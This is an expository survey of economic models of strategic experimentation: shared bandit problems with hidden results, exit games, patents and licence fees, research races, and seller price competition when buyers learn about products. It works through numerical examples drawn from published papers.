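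Chamley's book *Rational Herds* explains why beliefs still fall sharply when periods are short. As periods get shorter, the value of waiting one more period shrinks to zero, but the typical change in beliefs does not. In our two-owner example, a single period without investment always lowers an owner's belief from 0.7 to below 0.6, which is enough to end investment. *Delay and Learning in Coordination* (Chamley and Zhou, 2022) finds a related problem when an investment pays off only if enough others invest too. If periods are short, letting people wait and watch leads to less coordination than making everyone decide at once.

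Delay and herding can affect each other. In Wagner's (2018) investment model, a player may invest immediately if private information is of a kind that can start a cascade. If cascades are impossible, every robust equilibrium involves delay, and the others can infer something about what a player knows from how long he waits. *Investment Cycles, Strategic Delay, and Self-Reversing Cascades* (Peck and Yang, 2009) uses a model in which investment returns rise and fall over time, and compares outcomes with and without the option to wait. Letting investors wait shortened the herds in which everyone invested but made recessions longer.

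### When leaving is final

Investors in these models get private information only once, at the start, while owners who experiment keep getting more as long as they stock the product. Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille (2007), in *Social Learning in One-Arm Bandit Problems*, studied two such players who see each other's choices but not results, and can't return to the risky arm after leaving it. The 2004 version gives the example of fishermen at night, who can count the boats still at sea but can't see their catch.

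Because leaving is final, a player can't free-ride by pausing to watch her rival. She must keep trying the arm herself or give up. Rosenberg and colleagues prove that in every equilibrium of this game, a player works out how likely the arm is to be good from her own results alone, and leaves when this private belief falls below a cut-off. The cut-off changes over time, depending on whether her rival is still active.

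While her rival stays, a player's cut-off is below a lone player's, because his staying is good news and his future choices may tell her more. Her cut-off never rises during this time, and the longer he stays, the worse her own results have to be before she leaves. If he leaves, she faces a lone player's problem, with a belief that takes his departure into account. His departure usually makes her more pessimistic, but if he leaves very late, the good news from his long stay may outweigh the bad news from his departure.

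As in Renault and colleagues' game, the players can't keep each other in a bad market forever. If the market is good, there is a positive probability that both stay forever.

With many players, those who stay past the first period learn almost for certain whether the arm is good. Some players get such bad results in the first period that they leave, and more leave if the arm is bad, so the rest can infer its quality from the number who left. If the arm is bad, they all leave in the next period, and if it is good, they stay permanently. A player deciding whether to leave after the first period therefore expects to learn whether the arm is good if she stays one more period. If a good arm earns 1 per period on average, a bad one loses 1 and the discount factor δ is 0.9, she should stay as long as her private belief that the arm is good is above 1/11. Players who left a good arm after an unlucky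 first period can't correct their mistake.

This assumption suits fishermen who would have to pay to put to sea again, but it is a strong one for a shop that can easily reorder a product. Hörner and Skrzypacz note that players would sometimes want to go back. In 2016 they described the general problem, in which players see one another's choices but not the results, as largely unsolved.

### Waves of exit

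The sudden revelation after one period requires that results can be bad enough to drive someone out immediately. Murto and Välimäki (2011), in *Learning and Information Aggregation in an Exit Game*, instead assume that pessimism builds up slowly. As before, leaving is final and one success is conclusive, but now only about the firm's own product, because products can differ in quality. Good products are more common when overall demand is high.

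In the special case of two shops testing the same product, with the numbers from earlier sections (s = 1, g = 2 and m = 1), both owners start at a belief of 1/2. They keep the product until the belief of an owner without an order falls to 1/3, the cut-off for a lone owner. From then on, each owner without an order drops the product at a random time. While the other shop still stocks it, that good news exactly offsets her own lack of orders, so her belief stays at 1/3. If the other owner drops the product, her own belief falls to 1/5 or lower, and she immediately drops it too.

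With more shops, one exit makes all the remaining owners without an order want to leave. But if they all left at once, the number of shops still selling the product would show how many had succeeded, so any one of them would gain by waiting a moment to find out. Instead, each leaves with some probability. If anyone does, the others become more pessimistic and face the same decision again. Murto and Välimäki call this an exit wave. It ends when nobody leaves in a round, which restores some optimism, or when the last owner without an order has left.

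These waves remain unpredictable even with a very large number of firms, because information still comes out in random bursts. Unlike Chamley and Gale's investors, the firms can't stay uninformed forever, because those that remain keep getting results of their own.

Watching others makes firms stay longer, which helps those with good products and hurts those with bad ones. In the two-shop example, both owners abandon a good product about 15% of the time, compared with 25% for two owners who can't see each other. But if a good product takes a month on average to get its first order, they keep a bad one for about 31 days instead of 21. The gains and losses cancel out, and each owner's expected payoff at the start is 1.125, the same as if she were alone. She learns nothing from her rival before her belief that the product is good falls to 1/3, and at that point she is indifferent between staying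 and leaving. *Experimentation and Observational Learning in a Market with Exit*, an earlier paper by Murto and Välimäki, likewise found that almost all firms eventually make the right choice but stay in a bad market too long.

### Agreeing on the wrong arm

If players can switch back and forth between arms, will they all end up using the same one? Rothschild had raised this question about sellers who face the same demand but may settle on different prices. Aoyagi (1998), in *Mutual observability and the convergence of actions*, studied players who each have their own copy of the same two arms and see one another's choices but not the results. The paper shows that if the arms' success rates differ by at least a fixed margin, all the players eventually settle on the same arm with probability one in every Nash equilibrium.

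Roughly, two players can't disagree forever about which arm is better, because each learns her own arm's success rate very well. If one uses arm A forever and the other uses arm B, each sees the other stay with an arm that the other has had time to learn about, so they can't both keep believing their own arm is better. This argument fails when exit is irreversible, because an owner who has given up a good product can't return to it when she sees a rival keep selling it.

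Rivals may agree on the worse arm. In the single-trial equilibrium of the alternating game with hidden results, a good product fails its only trial half the time, and both owners then sell the established product forever. Agreement may also make the mistake harder to discover, because a rival who still stocked the good product might eventually have shown that it sells.

Results on agreement also depend on who can see whom. Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille extended the analysis to social networks in 2009, and their *Corrigendum to “Informational externalities and emergence of consensus”* (2024) corrected the condition for one of their results.

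Recent work by Narayanan connects cascades more directly to bandits. In his equilibria, the most optimistic player is always among the last to stop, but the rest need not stop in order of optimism. In one example, three players would stop after four, two and two failures if alone, and the third starts out slightly more pessimistic than the second. Together, they stop after three, one and two periods. The third player continues longer than the second to keep the first from giving up sooner. The second stops early because continuing would convince the others that the arm is good, and she could then learn nothing more from them.

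The most optimistic player still explores too little by his own standards. Narayanan finds that if the players can sign binding contracts in advance, the most optimistic one buys the rights to everyone's payoffs and has them explore as much as he thinks best. Narayanan suggests that this is one reason established firms buy start-ups working on the same idea.

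## Do rivals explore less when one's gain is the other's loss?

In most of the models so far, an owner doesn't care how well her rival does. But if two shops split a fixed number of customers, each may lose whatever the other gains. *Multiplayer Bandit Learning, from Competition to Cooperation* (Brânzei and Peres, 2019) compares players who want each other to fail with players who are indifferent to each other and players who work together.

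In the model, Alice and Bob each choose between a safe arm and a risky arm, at the same time, in every round. The safe arm succeeds with a known probability s, and the risky arm with an unknown probability that is the same for both players. A success gives a reward of 1. Each player sees which arm the other chose but not whether it succeeded. Each maximises their own discounted reward plus a fixed weight times the other's. At a weight of −1 they are rivals who care only about how far ahead they finish. At 0 they are neutral, and at 1 they cooperate fully.

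A lone player explores whenever s is below the risky arm's Gittins index, G. Write μ for the mean of the risky arm's success probability under the initial belief, and v for its variance. Brânzei and Peres prove that two pure rivals both explore in the first round if

s < μ + δv/2,

and that neither ever explores if

s > (δμ + G)/(1 + δ).

The first bound is above μ, where a myopic player would stop, so rivals still attach some value to information. The second is below G, so they give up on some arms that a lone player would try.

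Suppose every success probability between 0 and 1 is initially equally likely, so μ = 1/2 and v = 1/12, and let δ be 0.9. The index is then about 0.703. (*Gittens Index* (2019), a glossary entry, reproduces the value for δ = 0.75 from Gittins's 1979 table, which is 0.621.) Rivals certainly explore if s is below about 0.538 and certainly don't if s is above about 0.607.

### What a copier takes away

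If s is 0.65, Alice would explore if she were alone. But Bob can respond by staying on the safe arm in the round when she first explores and in the next one, and from then on using whichever arm she used one round earlier. He can't see her results, but her choices reflect what she has learned. Once he starts copying her, he earns on average what she earned one round earlier.

Alice loses an average of 0.15 on her first trial, since the risky arm pays 0.5 on average and the safe arm pays 0.65. Even if she learned the risky arm's exact success rate from that one trial, she would earn an average of only 0.711 per round afterwards, which is 0.061 more than the safe arm pays. A lone player would gain this amount in every later round, for a total worth 9 × 0.061 = 0.55. Against Bob, her advantage lasts only one round and is worth 0.9 × 0.061 = 0.055. She therefore finishes at least 0.095 behind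 him on average.

So neither explores, but each must be ready to copy the other. If Bob stayed on the safe arm whatever Alice did, she could explore as a lone player would and beat him.

At lower values of s, Alice gains more from being one round ahead than she loses by trying the risky arm first. Suppose s is 0.54, so the first trial lowers her expected reward by 0.04. It succeeds half the time, which raises her estimate of the risky arm to 2/3, and she uses it again. Otherwise she goes back to the safe arm. Her expected reward in the second round is 0.603, compared with 0.54 for Bob if he stays on the safe arm. The difference, discounted by one round, is 0.057. After that she knows at least as much as he does, so she needn't fall behind. Brânzei and Peres show that she also comes out ahead if he tries the risky arm in the second round.

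This advantage depends on Bob not seeing Alice's results. If he saw them, he would learn as much from her trial as she did, and pure rivals would do best to be myopic. With these beliefs, they would explore only if s were below 1/2, so hiding results makes them explore more.

For this uniform prior, Brânzei and Peres also derive tighter bounds as δ approaches 1. The other rows of the table come from putting lower values of δ into their inequalities.

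| δ | A lone player explores below | Rivals certainly explore below | Rivals certainly don't explore above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.621 | 0.545 | 0.569 |
| 0.9 | 0.703 | 0.552 | 0.580 |
| Close to 1 | Close to 1 | 0.556 | 0.586 |

A very patient lone player tries the risky arm unless the safe one almost always succeeds, because she has a long time to profit from what she learns. Patience makes little difference to rivals, since a lead of one round is worth about the same however long the game lasts. Brânzei and Peres conjecture that a single threshold separates the values of s at which rivals explore from those at which they don't.

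### Players who cooperate or are neutral

If the players cooperate, copying is a reason to explore more. When s equals the index of 0.703, Alice only breaks even by exploring. Bob, copying her as before, avoids the expected loss on the first trial and earns 0.9 × (0.703 − 0.5) = 0.18 more than he would have on the safe arm. Together they gain, so they should still explore when s is a little higher. Brânzei and Peres's argument guarantees this up to about 0.712 in the example and rules out exploration only above 0.974, so it places the cooperative threshold only somewhere between those values.

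Neutral players are in much the same position as Renault and colleagues' two owners with hidden results. If s is below the index, at least one player is certain to explore eventually in every Nash equilibrium. If s is also above the level at which pure rivals stop exploring, both players earn strictly more in a perfect Bayesian equilibrium than they would alone. At δ = 0.9, both conditions hold when s is between 0.580 and 0.703. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium, like sequential equilibrium, excludes threats that a player would not want to carry out.

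The proof uses the result for pure rivals. Suppose Bob earned only as much as a lone player. He could instead stay on the safe arm until Alice explored and then play as if his only aim were to beat her, which would succeed at these values of s. Alice can always earn what a lone player earns by ignoring him, so Bob would earn more than that, and his original strategy can't have been a best response.

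Two players eventually settle on the same arm with probability one in every Nash equilibrium, whether they are neutral or pure rivals, provided the risky arm has no chance of being exactly as good as the safe one. Aoyagi had proved a similar result for neutral players. Rivals are harder to analyse, because a player might stay on the worse arm to avoid alerting the other to the better one. But pure rivals can't both gain from doing this forever, because one's gain is the other's loss.

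Rivals may still agree on the wrong arm. At s = 0.6 and δ = 0.9, two pure rivals use the safe arm forever without trying the risky one, although it has a 40% chance of being better. Cooperating players may never agree on an arm. Brânzei and Peres construct a Nash equilibrium in which both players know that the risky arm is better, yet Bob keeps returning to the safe one at regular intervals because Alice would otherwise switch to it for good. She would have no reason to carry out this threat, so the example is weak evidence of how real partners would behave.

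### Making copiers pay

Brânzei and Peres end by asking whether patents could restore some of the lost exploration, for instance by giving Alice a share of what Bob earns on an arm she tried first. Acemoglu, Bimpikis and Ozdaglar had already answered a similar question, about firms whose successes others can copy, in *Experimentation, Patents, and Innovation* (2011).

Suppose two firms each have their own project, which succeeds with probability 0.4. A success is worth 1 to a firm that has it to itself, or 0.8 to each firm if both use it. A firm can try its own project or copy the other's success, but it can't change course afterwards. The firm that goes first expects 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, because the other will copy any success. The firm that waits expects 0.32 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.56, because it can copy a success or, after a failure, try its own project without being copied.

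Both firms therefore want to wait. In the symmetric equilibrium, each starts at a random time and has an expected payoff of only 0.32, the same as if it had started immediately. If the discount rate is 10% a year, the first attempt comes after 3.75 years on average. A planner would have one firm start immediately, which would raise the total expected payoff from 0.64 to 0.88.

Now suppose a firm that copies must pay the innovator a licence fee of 0.35. Going first is then worth 0.46, and waiting for the other firm to try is worth 0.42. If both tried at once, each would expect 0.40, so one would rather wait. In every equilibrium one firm starts immediately and the other copies it if it succeeds, as the planner would want. Any fee of at least 0.3 but less than 0.4 has this effect. With a lower fee the firms may still delay, and with a higher one neither would copy.

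Preventing copying is sometimes the right policy. If a shared success were worth only 0.5 to each firm, the planner would have both firms try their own projects at once, for a total of 0.8. The symmetric equilibrium without patents yields half that. A fee above 0.1 makes copying unprofitable, so both start immediately.

Subsidies don't work as well as licence fees. In the first example, if the government pays less than 0.4 for each attempt, the equilibrium with delays survives. If it pays 0.4 or more, there is an equilibrium in which both firms start at once and neither can benefit from the other's success. A firm receives the subsidy whatever the other firm does, but it collects a licence fee only when the other firm copies it, so the fee rewards going first without making both firms want to do it.

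To set the right fee, a government must know the chance of success and how much copying reduces profits. Acemoglu and colleagues also consider firms with private information about their own projects. Patents still tend to shorten delays in this case, but usually can't achieve the planner's solution. Delay also becomes less wasteful, because firms with more promising projects go first. In one example, the equilibrium with delays produces more total profit than ordering a randomly chosen firm to start at once if a shared success is worth at least about 90% as much to each firm as an exclusive one.

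### When racing outweighs free-riding

A patent strong enough to stop copying may leave the losing firm worse off than it was before the discovery. Firms then have reason to explore to avoid losing the race, a motive the planner does not share.

To see when this matters more than free-riding, take two firms that are about to abandon a research project. Each can earn s = 1 per unit of time from its existing business, and research earns nothing until a breakthrough. If the project is good, a firm researching full-time makes breakthroughs at rate λ. After the first one, the winner earns W per unit of time and the loser earns L. As before, m is r/λ, and here it equals 1. A firm will continue by itself if

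p(W − s)/m > s,

while the planner also counts the effect on the loser and would continue if

p[(W − s) + (L − s)]/m > s.

The two conditions are the same only if L = s, which means a breakthrough leaves the loser as well off as before. The table shows different ways to divide a total of 6 between the winner and the loser.

| Winner's payoff W | Loser's payoff L | A firm would explore alone down to | Planner's cut-off |
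|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

In the first two rows, each firm would benefit from the other's breakthrough, so the firms stop exploring too early. In the last row, the winner takes everything and the firms explore for too long. A firm would explore down to 0.20 even if its rival had already stopped, and it has more reason to do so while the rival is still exploring.

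*Sharing Credit for Joint Research* proves that equilibrium is efficient only in the borderline case where L equals s, whatever the winner's payoff. Neither equal sharing nor winner-take-all is generally efficient. A contract that gives the loser the right amount works even if the partners can't observe one another's effort. It fails if some partners are more productive than others, because one bonus for the winner can't give all of them the right incentive.

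Besanko and Wu (2013), in *The Impact of Market Structure and Learning*, had found the same division when comparing competing firms with firms that coordinate their research. Competitors invest no more than cooperating firms would if a discovery helps the other firms, and at least as much if it hurts them. But research that is excessive for the firms may not be excessive for society, since customers may gain from a discovery that hurts a competitor. Besanko and Wu found that cooperation can lower social welfare in this case.

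Brânzei and Peres's pure rivals explore less than a lone player would, even though each is hurt by the other's success, because neither can keep a discovery to itself for more than a round. In a race, by contrast, the first success shuts the other firm out, so that firm can't catch up by copying.

A race does not necessarily lead firms to explore too much if the safe method can also win it. *Do Stronger Patents Lead to Faster Innovation?* (Das and Klein, 2020) studies two firms seeking the same breakthrough, each of which can use an established method or a new one that may not work. If the firms are equally good with the new method, they make the same choices as a cartel maximising their joint profit, however strong the patent.

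If one firm is better with the new method, the weaker firm uses it for longer than the cartel would want. Each of the weaker firm's failures makes the stronger firm more pessimistic about the method. With strong patents, the weaker firm keeps trying partly to discourage its rival, even when the established method gives it a better immediate chance of success. It gives up early when patents are weak, because its failures would discourage a rival whose success it would share. A breakthrough is expected soonest at an intermediate level of patent protection. Das and Klein suggest that this could help explain why pharmaceutical research became less productive as patent protection grew stronger, though their model shows only that this is possible.

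### Competing for the safe arm

Rivals may also compete for the option they would fall back on. Suppose two shops each have a new product to test, but the wholesaler of the established product will supply only one of them at a time. *Strategic Experimentation with Congestion* (Thomas, 2021) models this problem with two players. Occupying the safe arm, here the established product, gives a player a strategic advantage as well as the arm's payoff, so the arm is more attractive than it would be without a competitor.

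An earlier version, *Experimentation with Congestion* (Thomas, 2011), considers players who can't return to their risky arms after taking the safe one. A planner would have them explore for longer than each would alone, because only one of them can have the safe arm. In equilibrium they always explore less than the planner would want, because each tries to avoid being left without the safe arm.

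## Can price competition for a single buyer restore efficient exploration?

Licence fees can reward an explorer whose trials benefit others. Prices can do the same if the explorer is a buyer and the arms are sellers, because a seller who wants her to try its good can charge her less.

Bergemann and Välimäki (1996), in *Learning and Strategic Pricing*, studied a buyer who purchases repeatedly from competing sellers without knowing at first how much she will value each seller's good. At fixed prices she faces an ordinary bandit problem, but when the sellers set prices she cannot rely on the Gittins index. Bergemann and Välimäki proved that every Markov perfect equilibrium is still efficient. Kehoe, Larsen and Pastorino (2022), in *Dynamic Competition in the Era of Big Data*, describe the model as having two sellers with one good each, both of whom see what the buyer has bought and how well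 she liked it.

### Paying the buyer to explore

Suppose the buyer makes two purchases, production costs nothing and nobody discounts. Seller A's good is worth 1 to her. Seller B's good is worth 2 with probability 0.4 and nothing otherwise, and buying it once reveals which. If she buys from A twice, the total value is 2. If she tries B's good first, she gets 0.8 on average from that purchase and 1.4 on average from the second, when she can choose the better good. The total is 2.2, so a planner would have her try B's good first.

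At fixed prices, the buyer might explore on her own. The two-period counterpart of the Gittins index for B's good is 8/7, or about 1.14, so she explores as long as B's price is no more than about 0.14 above A's.

If the sellers choose their prices, we start with the second period. Nobody has any further use for information then, so the better good sells. The other seller is willing to cut its price to zero, and the winner charges the difference in value between the two goods.

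| What the buyer knows in period 2 | Sale | Buyer's surplus | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new, because she bought from A | A sells at 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| B's good is worth 2 | B sells at 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B's good is worth 0 | A sells at 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average if she tried B's good | | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Trying B's good raises the total value of the second period from 1 to 1.4 but cuts the buyer's share from 0.8 to 0.4, because competition leaves her with the value of the second-best good. While she is unsure about B's good, the two goods are worth 1 and 0.8 to her, so the sellers have to compete hard. Once she knows its value, one good is clearly better, and its seller can charge for the difference.

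*Comparison Shopping* (2023) finds an extreme version of this effect in a model where a buyer can investigate two goods before buying either. If learning has any cost and the sellers see what she has learned before they set prices, she learns nothing and keeps the whole surplus. Neither seller can reward her for learning, because they set prices only afterwards.

In our example B can reward her, because it sets its first price before she learns anything. A won't make the first sale for less than 0.4, because it earns 0.6 in the second period if she tries B's good and only 0.2 if she doesn't. At that price, buying from A gives her 0.6 now and 0.8 later, a total of 1.4. Buying from B gives her 0.8 now and 0.4 later, minus B's price. To match A's offer, B has to charge −0.2, paying her to take the good.

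B loses 0.2 on this sale and expects to earn 0.4 in the second period. Its expected total profit is 0.2, the amount by which exploration raises the total value.

B can afford this only because A, looking ahead, is unwilling to sell at zero. If A ignored the future, it would accept a price of zero, and B would have to pay the buyer 0.6, more than the 0.4 it could hope to recover. Like the free-riders in earlier sections, A wants someone else to run the trial. But A can act on this only by asking a higher price, which makes the trial cheaper for B.

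### What a losing seller offers

So far we have assumed that A offers its good at 0.4, the lowest price it would be happy to sell at. But A doesn't expect to make the sale, so it could ask for less without expecting to lose by it. Suppose it asks for 0.2. B then has to pay the buyer 0.4 and makes no profit overall, while A still earns 0.6. If the buyer unexpectedly accepted A's offer, A would end up with only 0.4 and regret the offer.

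Bergemann and Välimäki rule out such offers by requiring equilibria to be *cautious*, meaning that a losing seller may not offer a price it would regret if the buyer accepted. Kehoe and colleagues impose this by requiring the loser to be indifferent between selling and not selling. Without this refinement, A's losing offer can be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.4, given the second-period prices in the table. The buyer explores in all of these equilibria, so the refinement affects only how she and B divide the gains.

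In the cautious equilibrium, the winner is the seller whose sale maximizes the total payoff. The winner raises its price until the buyer is indifferent between the two offers, and the loser is indifferent between making the sale and losing it. If giving the sale to the other seller would increase the total payoff, the winner would therefore gain the whole increase, so it would raise its price and let the other seller make the sale.

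| First sale | Buyer's total | A's total | B's total | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B sells at −0.2 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| A sells at 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 2.0 |

B's good is worth 0.8 on average in the first period and A's is worth 1, and B's price of −0.2 is the difference. Bergemann and Välimäki call this pricing rule "seemingly myopic" because the sellers would use the same rule if there were no second period. The second period doesn't affect B's price because A and the buyer together get 1 from it whatever she learns. Her learning makes A 0.4 better off and her 0.4 worse off. A's minimum price is therefore 0.4 higher than it would otherwise be, which lets B charge 0.4 more, but B has to give the buyer the same amount to compensate her for what she loses by learning.

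The rule determines the price but not which seller makes the sale. A truly myopic seller would never pay a buyer to take its good.

The same rule applies to the shop's new product from the first section if the buyer is now the explorer, B sells the new product and A sells the established one. Efficient exploration again continues until the buyer's belief p falls to 1/3. B charges the difference in average value, 2p − 1, which is zero at a belief of 1/2 and falls to −1/3 just before B gives up. The buyer then switches to A at a price of 1/3. If the new product is shown to be good before B gives up, B's price jumps to 1. Starting from a belief of 1/2, B's average profit is 0.125 per unit of time, the same as the lone shop owner's gain from exploring. Like the lone owner, the buyer abandons a good product half the time.

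### More than two sellers

In *Dynamic price competition* (2006), Bergemann and Välimäki extended their analysis to one buyer and many sellers. The value of a purchase may depend on what the buyer has bought before, for instance because she forms habits or sellers improve with practice. They found that an infinite-horizon version has an efficient equilibrium. In the 2003 working paper, they describe an equilibrium in which each seller earns its marginal contribution, the amount by which its presence raises the total payoff.

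Each seller also earns its marginal contribution in the two-period example. The total payoff is 2.2. It would be 2 without B, which earns 0.2, and 1.6 without A, which earns 0.6. A seller that receives its marginal contribution gains from changing its behaviour only if the change also raises the total payoff.

Kehoe and colleagues note that payoffs in the 2006 model change predictably, whereas a buyer who is learning about a good can't predict what she will find. They show that with three sellers this uncertainty can make an equilibrium inefficient, even if each seller sells only one good.

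In one of their examples, A's good is worth 11 with probability 0.3 and 2 otherwise, B's is worth 9 with probability 0.6 and 1 otherwise, and C's is always worth 5. Buying A's or B's good once reveals its value. The two periods have weights of 0.05 and 0.95. A planner would try B's good first and switch to C's if it disappointed, for an average value of 7.32. In equilibrium, A makes the first sale and B takes over if A's good disappoints, for an average value of 7.23.

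C would like B to make the first sale, because if B's product then disappointed the buyer, C would win the second sale at a price of 0.3. From the published numbers, we calculate that this chance is worth 0.114 to C, while A would lose 0.021 by giving up the first sale. The buyer and B are indifferent. C could compensate A and still gain, but it can only offer a price for its own product. With two sellers this problem doesn't arise, because the only losing seller is also the one whose offer sets the winner's price.

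### Sellers with several products

Many sellers offer a range of products, and a buyer can learn about the whole range from one purchase. Kehoe and colleagues find that the outcome with two such sellers is still efficient if each seller's products are all equally informative about whether its brand suits the buyer.

The price is no longer just the difference in current values. When the buyer chooses one brand, she gives up the chance to learn which of the other brand's products suit her best, so the winner has to compensate her with a lower price. The winner's price falls when its rival switches to a more revealing product and rises when the rival switches back, which might look like random sales to an outsider. If her tastes for the two brands are perfectly correlated, so that either both brands suit her or neither does, the seller of the more revealing product can instead charge a premium.

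A seller whose products differ in how much they reveal may choose the wrong one to sell. Suppose brand A suits the buyer with probability 0.6. Its main product is worth on average 10 to her if the brand suits her and 0 if it doesn't, but experiences with it vary so much that she learns almost nothing from one purchase. Its basic product is worth 4, but she learns from it whether the brand suits her. A rival's product is always worth 5.8. There are again two periods, with no discounting.

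Selling the main product twice yields a total of 12. Selling the basic one first yields 4, followed by 10 if the brand suits her and 5.8 from the rival if it doesn't, for an average total of 12.32, so the planner prefers to start with the basic product. But if the brand doesn't suit her, the rival will charge 1.8, the difference between 5.8 and the 4 she could still get from A. Together, A and the buyer therefore expect only 11.6 from starting with the basic product, compared with 12 from the main one. A sells her the main product, and she learns less than the planner would want.

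Kehoe and colleagues argue that a seller can also reveal too much. We use different numbers from those in their example, because with theirs the planner would start with the rival's product. Suppose the basic product is worth 4.5, and the main one, if the brand suits the buyer, is worth 20 half the time and nothing the other half. A planner would start with the main product, for a total of 13.06 against 12.82 with the basic one. But even if the brand suits her, the main product may disappoint and send her to the rival. A and the buyer together expect 12.15 if she starts with the main product and 12.30 if she starts with the basic one, so A sells her the basic one. A prefers it because the basic product, which reveals more, lowers the chance that she will switch to the rival from 0.7 to 0.4, and A doesn't count the rival's lost profit.

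Stronger competition can solve both problems. If at least two sellers offer every product, prices fall to cost and the buyer keeps the whole value of what she learns. In the first example, she would then get the full 2.2 by trying B's good, so nobody would have to pay her to do it. But Kehoe and colleagues show that a single seller with an exclusive product can make the outcome inefficient again, even if that seller never makes a sale. So a market may be inefficient even when every purchase takes place at cost.

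### Firms that bid for a worker

Felli and Harris (1996), in *Learning, Wage Dynamics, and Firm-Specific Human Capital*, found that the equilibrium is also efficient in a labour market where firms compete through wages for a worker. The firms take the place of the sellers, and the worker takes the place of the buyer. What the worker and the firms learn about how well she suits a job is a form of human capital. With the numbers from the two-period example, firm B would pay the worker 1 in the first period although it expected her to produce only 0.8.

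The outcome is inefficient here too when firms choose more than the wage. In *Firm-Specific Training* (2013), Felli and Harris let each firm choose whether to put the worker to work or train her. Her employer takes her preferences into account because its offer has to attract her, but the other firm can't influence whether she gets training.

Whether a worker gets too much or too little training depends on what the training does. If it speeds up everything that would have happened on the job, including the discovery that she would do better elsewhere, the other firm gains because she moves to it sooner. Her employer ignores this gain and trains her too little. If training makes her more productive in her current job without revealing more about her, she is less likely to move, or moves later, and the other firm loses. Her employer ignores this loss and trains her too much. In both cases,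 workers change jobs less often than would be efficient.

### Personalised prices for eBay buyers

The efficiency result requires sellers to set a separate price for each buyer and to know how much she liked her past purchases. Each buyer must also learn only from her own experience, because *Experimentation in Markets* (2000) finds that a market can experiment too much when buyers learn from one another. Kehoe and colleagues say they are describing a world that firms are moving towards, not the present one.

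To estimate the effect of such prices, they used 28,640 cases between 2014 and 2017 in which an eBay buyer bought a new smartphone or tablet and later bought another. They treated a five-star rating as a good experience and any lower rating as a bad one. They used buyers who had rated the same product twice to estimate how reliably one experience shows whether a brand suits someone. They estimated that buyers suited to Apple or Samsung have a good experience at least 96% of the time, and assumed that buyers not suited to the brand have a bad experience equally often. They then simulated a switch from uniform to personalised prices.

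| Average change per buyer per year | US dollars |
|---|---|
| Buyer's surplus | +108.30 |
| Apple's profit | −83.19 |
| Samsung's profit | −24.99 |
| Total | +0.12 |

Buyers who are about equally optimistic about the two brands gain because both firms compete for them. Buyers who are confident that only one brand suits them tend to lose because the firms compete less for them. This is also why the buyer's surplus fell in the two-period example when she learned which good was better.

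The simulation suggests that personalised prices would mainly move money from sellers to buyers, at least among eBay users. It is weak evidence on exploration because the prices in the data didn't depend on a buyer's past experience, so no seller was offering particular buyers lower prices to try its products. The estimate of how much buyers learn about Apple's products also comes from only 79 pairs of ratings. The overall effect was different in the paper's 2017 version, which used a different sample and in which buyers gained more than the firms lost.

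## What happens when many buyers learn from the same sales?

When a single buyer chooses between two sellers, prices can lead her to explore efficiently because everyone affected by a trial has some influence on its price. But product reviews and published sales figures let one purchase inform many buyers, most of whom have no part in the sale.

### Why a market can explore too much

Suppose the two-period example from the previous section has two buyers. Seller A's good is still worth 1 to each of them. Seller B's good is worth 2 to both with probability p = 0.22 and nothing to either otherwise. If either buyer tries it in the first period, both learn its value. Each seller can offer each buyer a separate price.

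As before, each buyer's surplus in the second period equals the value of the second-best good. If nobody has tried B's good, that value is 0.44. After a trial, it is 1 if B's good turned out well and 0 if it didn't, with an expected value of 0.22. A trial therefore lowers each buyer's second-period surplus by 0.22 on average, while both sellers gain.

| Effect of a trial by buyer 1 | Change in expected payoff |
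|---|---|
| Value given up in the first period | −0.56 |
| Buyer 1's later surplus | −0.22 |
| A's later profit | +0.44 |
| B's later profit | +0.44 |
| Total for buyer 1 and the two sellers | +0.10 |
| Buyer 2's later surplus | −0.22 |
| Total for everyone | −0.12 |

The trial takes place although it lowers the total payoff. A won't sell to buyer 1 for less than 0.44, because it would lose that much by preventing the trial. B can therefore win her by paying her 0.34 to take its good, which is less than the 0.44 it expects to earn later, and nobody has to compensate buyer 2.

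With two buyers, a planner would want a trial only if p were at least 1/4, but the market runs one whenever p is above 1/5. With N buyers, the planner's cut-off is 1/(N + 2) and the market's is 1/(2N + 1). The two are equal for a single buyer, and for ten buyers they are 0.083 and 0.048.

In *Experimentation in Markets*, Bergemann and Välimäki found the same bias in a model where a new product enters a market and everyone can observe its performance. The working paper *Market Experimentation and Pricing* (Bergemann and Välimäki, 1996) calls the buyers "information averse" and shows that the inefficiency grows with the number of buyers. The market explores too much because the information from one buyer's exploration hurts the others, whereas in Cripps, Keller and Rady's game that information helps the other players, so each player explores too little.

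Buyers dislike information in the example because their surplus rises with the belief p only until the two goods look equally attractive, at p = 1/2, and is flat after that. Information moves the belief up or down but leaves its average unchanged. Buyers gain nothing more when the belief rises past 1/2, but they lose when it falls below. Information can raise a seller's expected profit, because that profit can't fall below zero but grows as the seller's good becomes more attractive than its rival's.

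The bias fades if the new product enters many separate markets. Bergemann and Välimäki proved that sales approach the efficient path as the number of markets grows. The example suggests why, if B sells in every market but each market has its own established seller. A trial in one market hurts the buyers in the others, but it benefits the established sellers there by the same amount. Neither group influences the price of the trial, but this creates no bias because the loss and the gain cancel out. Only the other buyers in the same market suffer a loss that nothing offsets, and they become a small part of the whole as markets are added. With two buyers in each of ten markets, we calculate that trials begin at a belief of 0.043, compared with 0.045 for the planner.

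### When buyers have different tastes

The buyers so far have all ranked the two goods the same way, so one seller could win the whole market. Bergemann and Välimäki (1997) let buyers' tastes differ in *Market Diffusion with Two-Sided Learning*, and both sellers then keep some customers. A QuantEcon online lecture of the same title works through this model with specific numbers and computer code.

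Buyers are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1, and each buys one unit at every moment. A buyer at position z gets 4 + z from the established product and q + 1 − z from the new one. The quality q of the new product is either 3.1 or 4.9, and p is the probability that it is 4.9. Everyone sees a noisy record of the new product's performance, which becomes informative faster when more people buy it. Nobody discounts future payoffs, so the solution is the limit as players become very patient.

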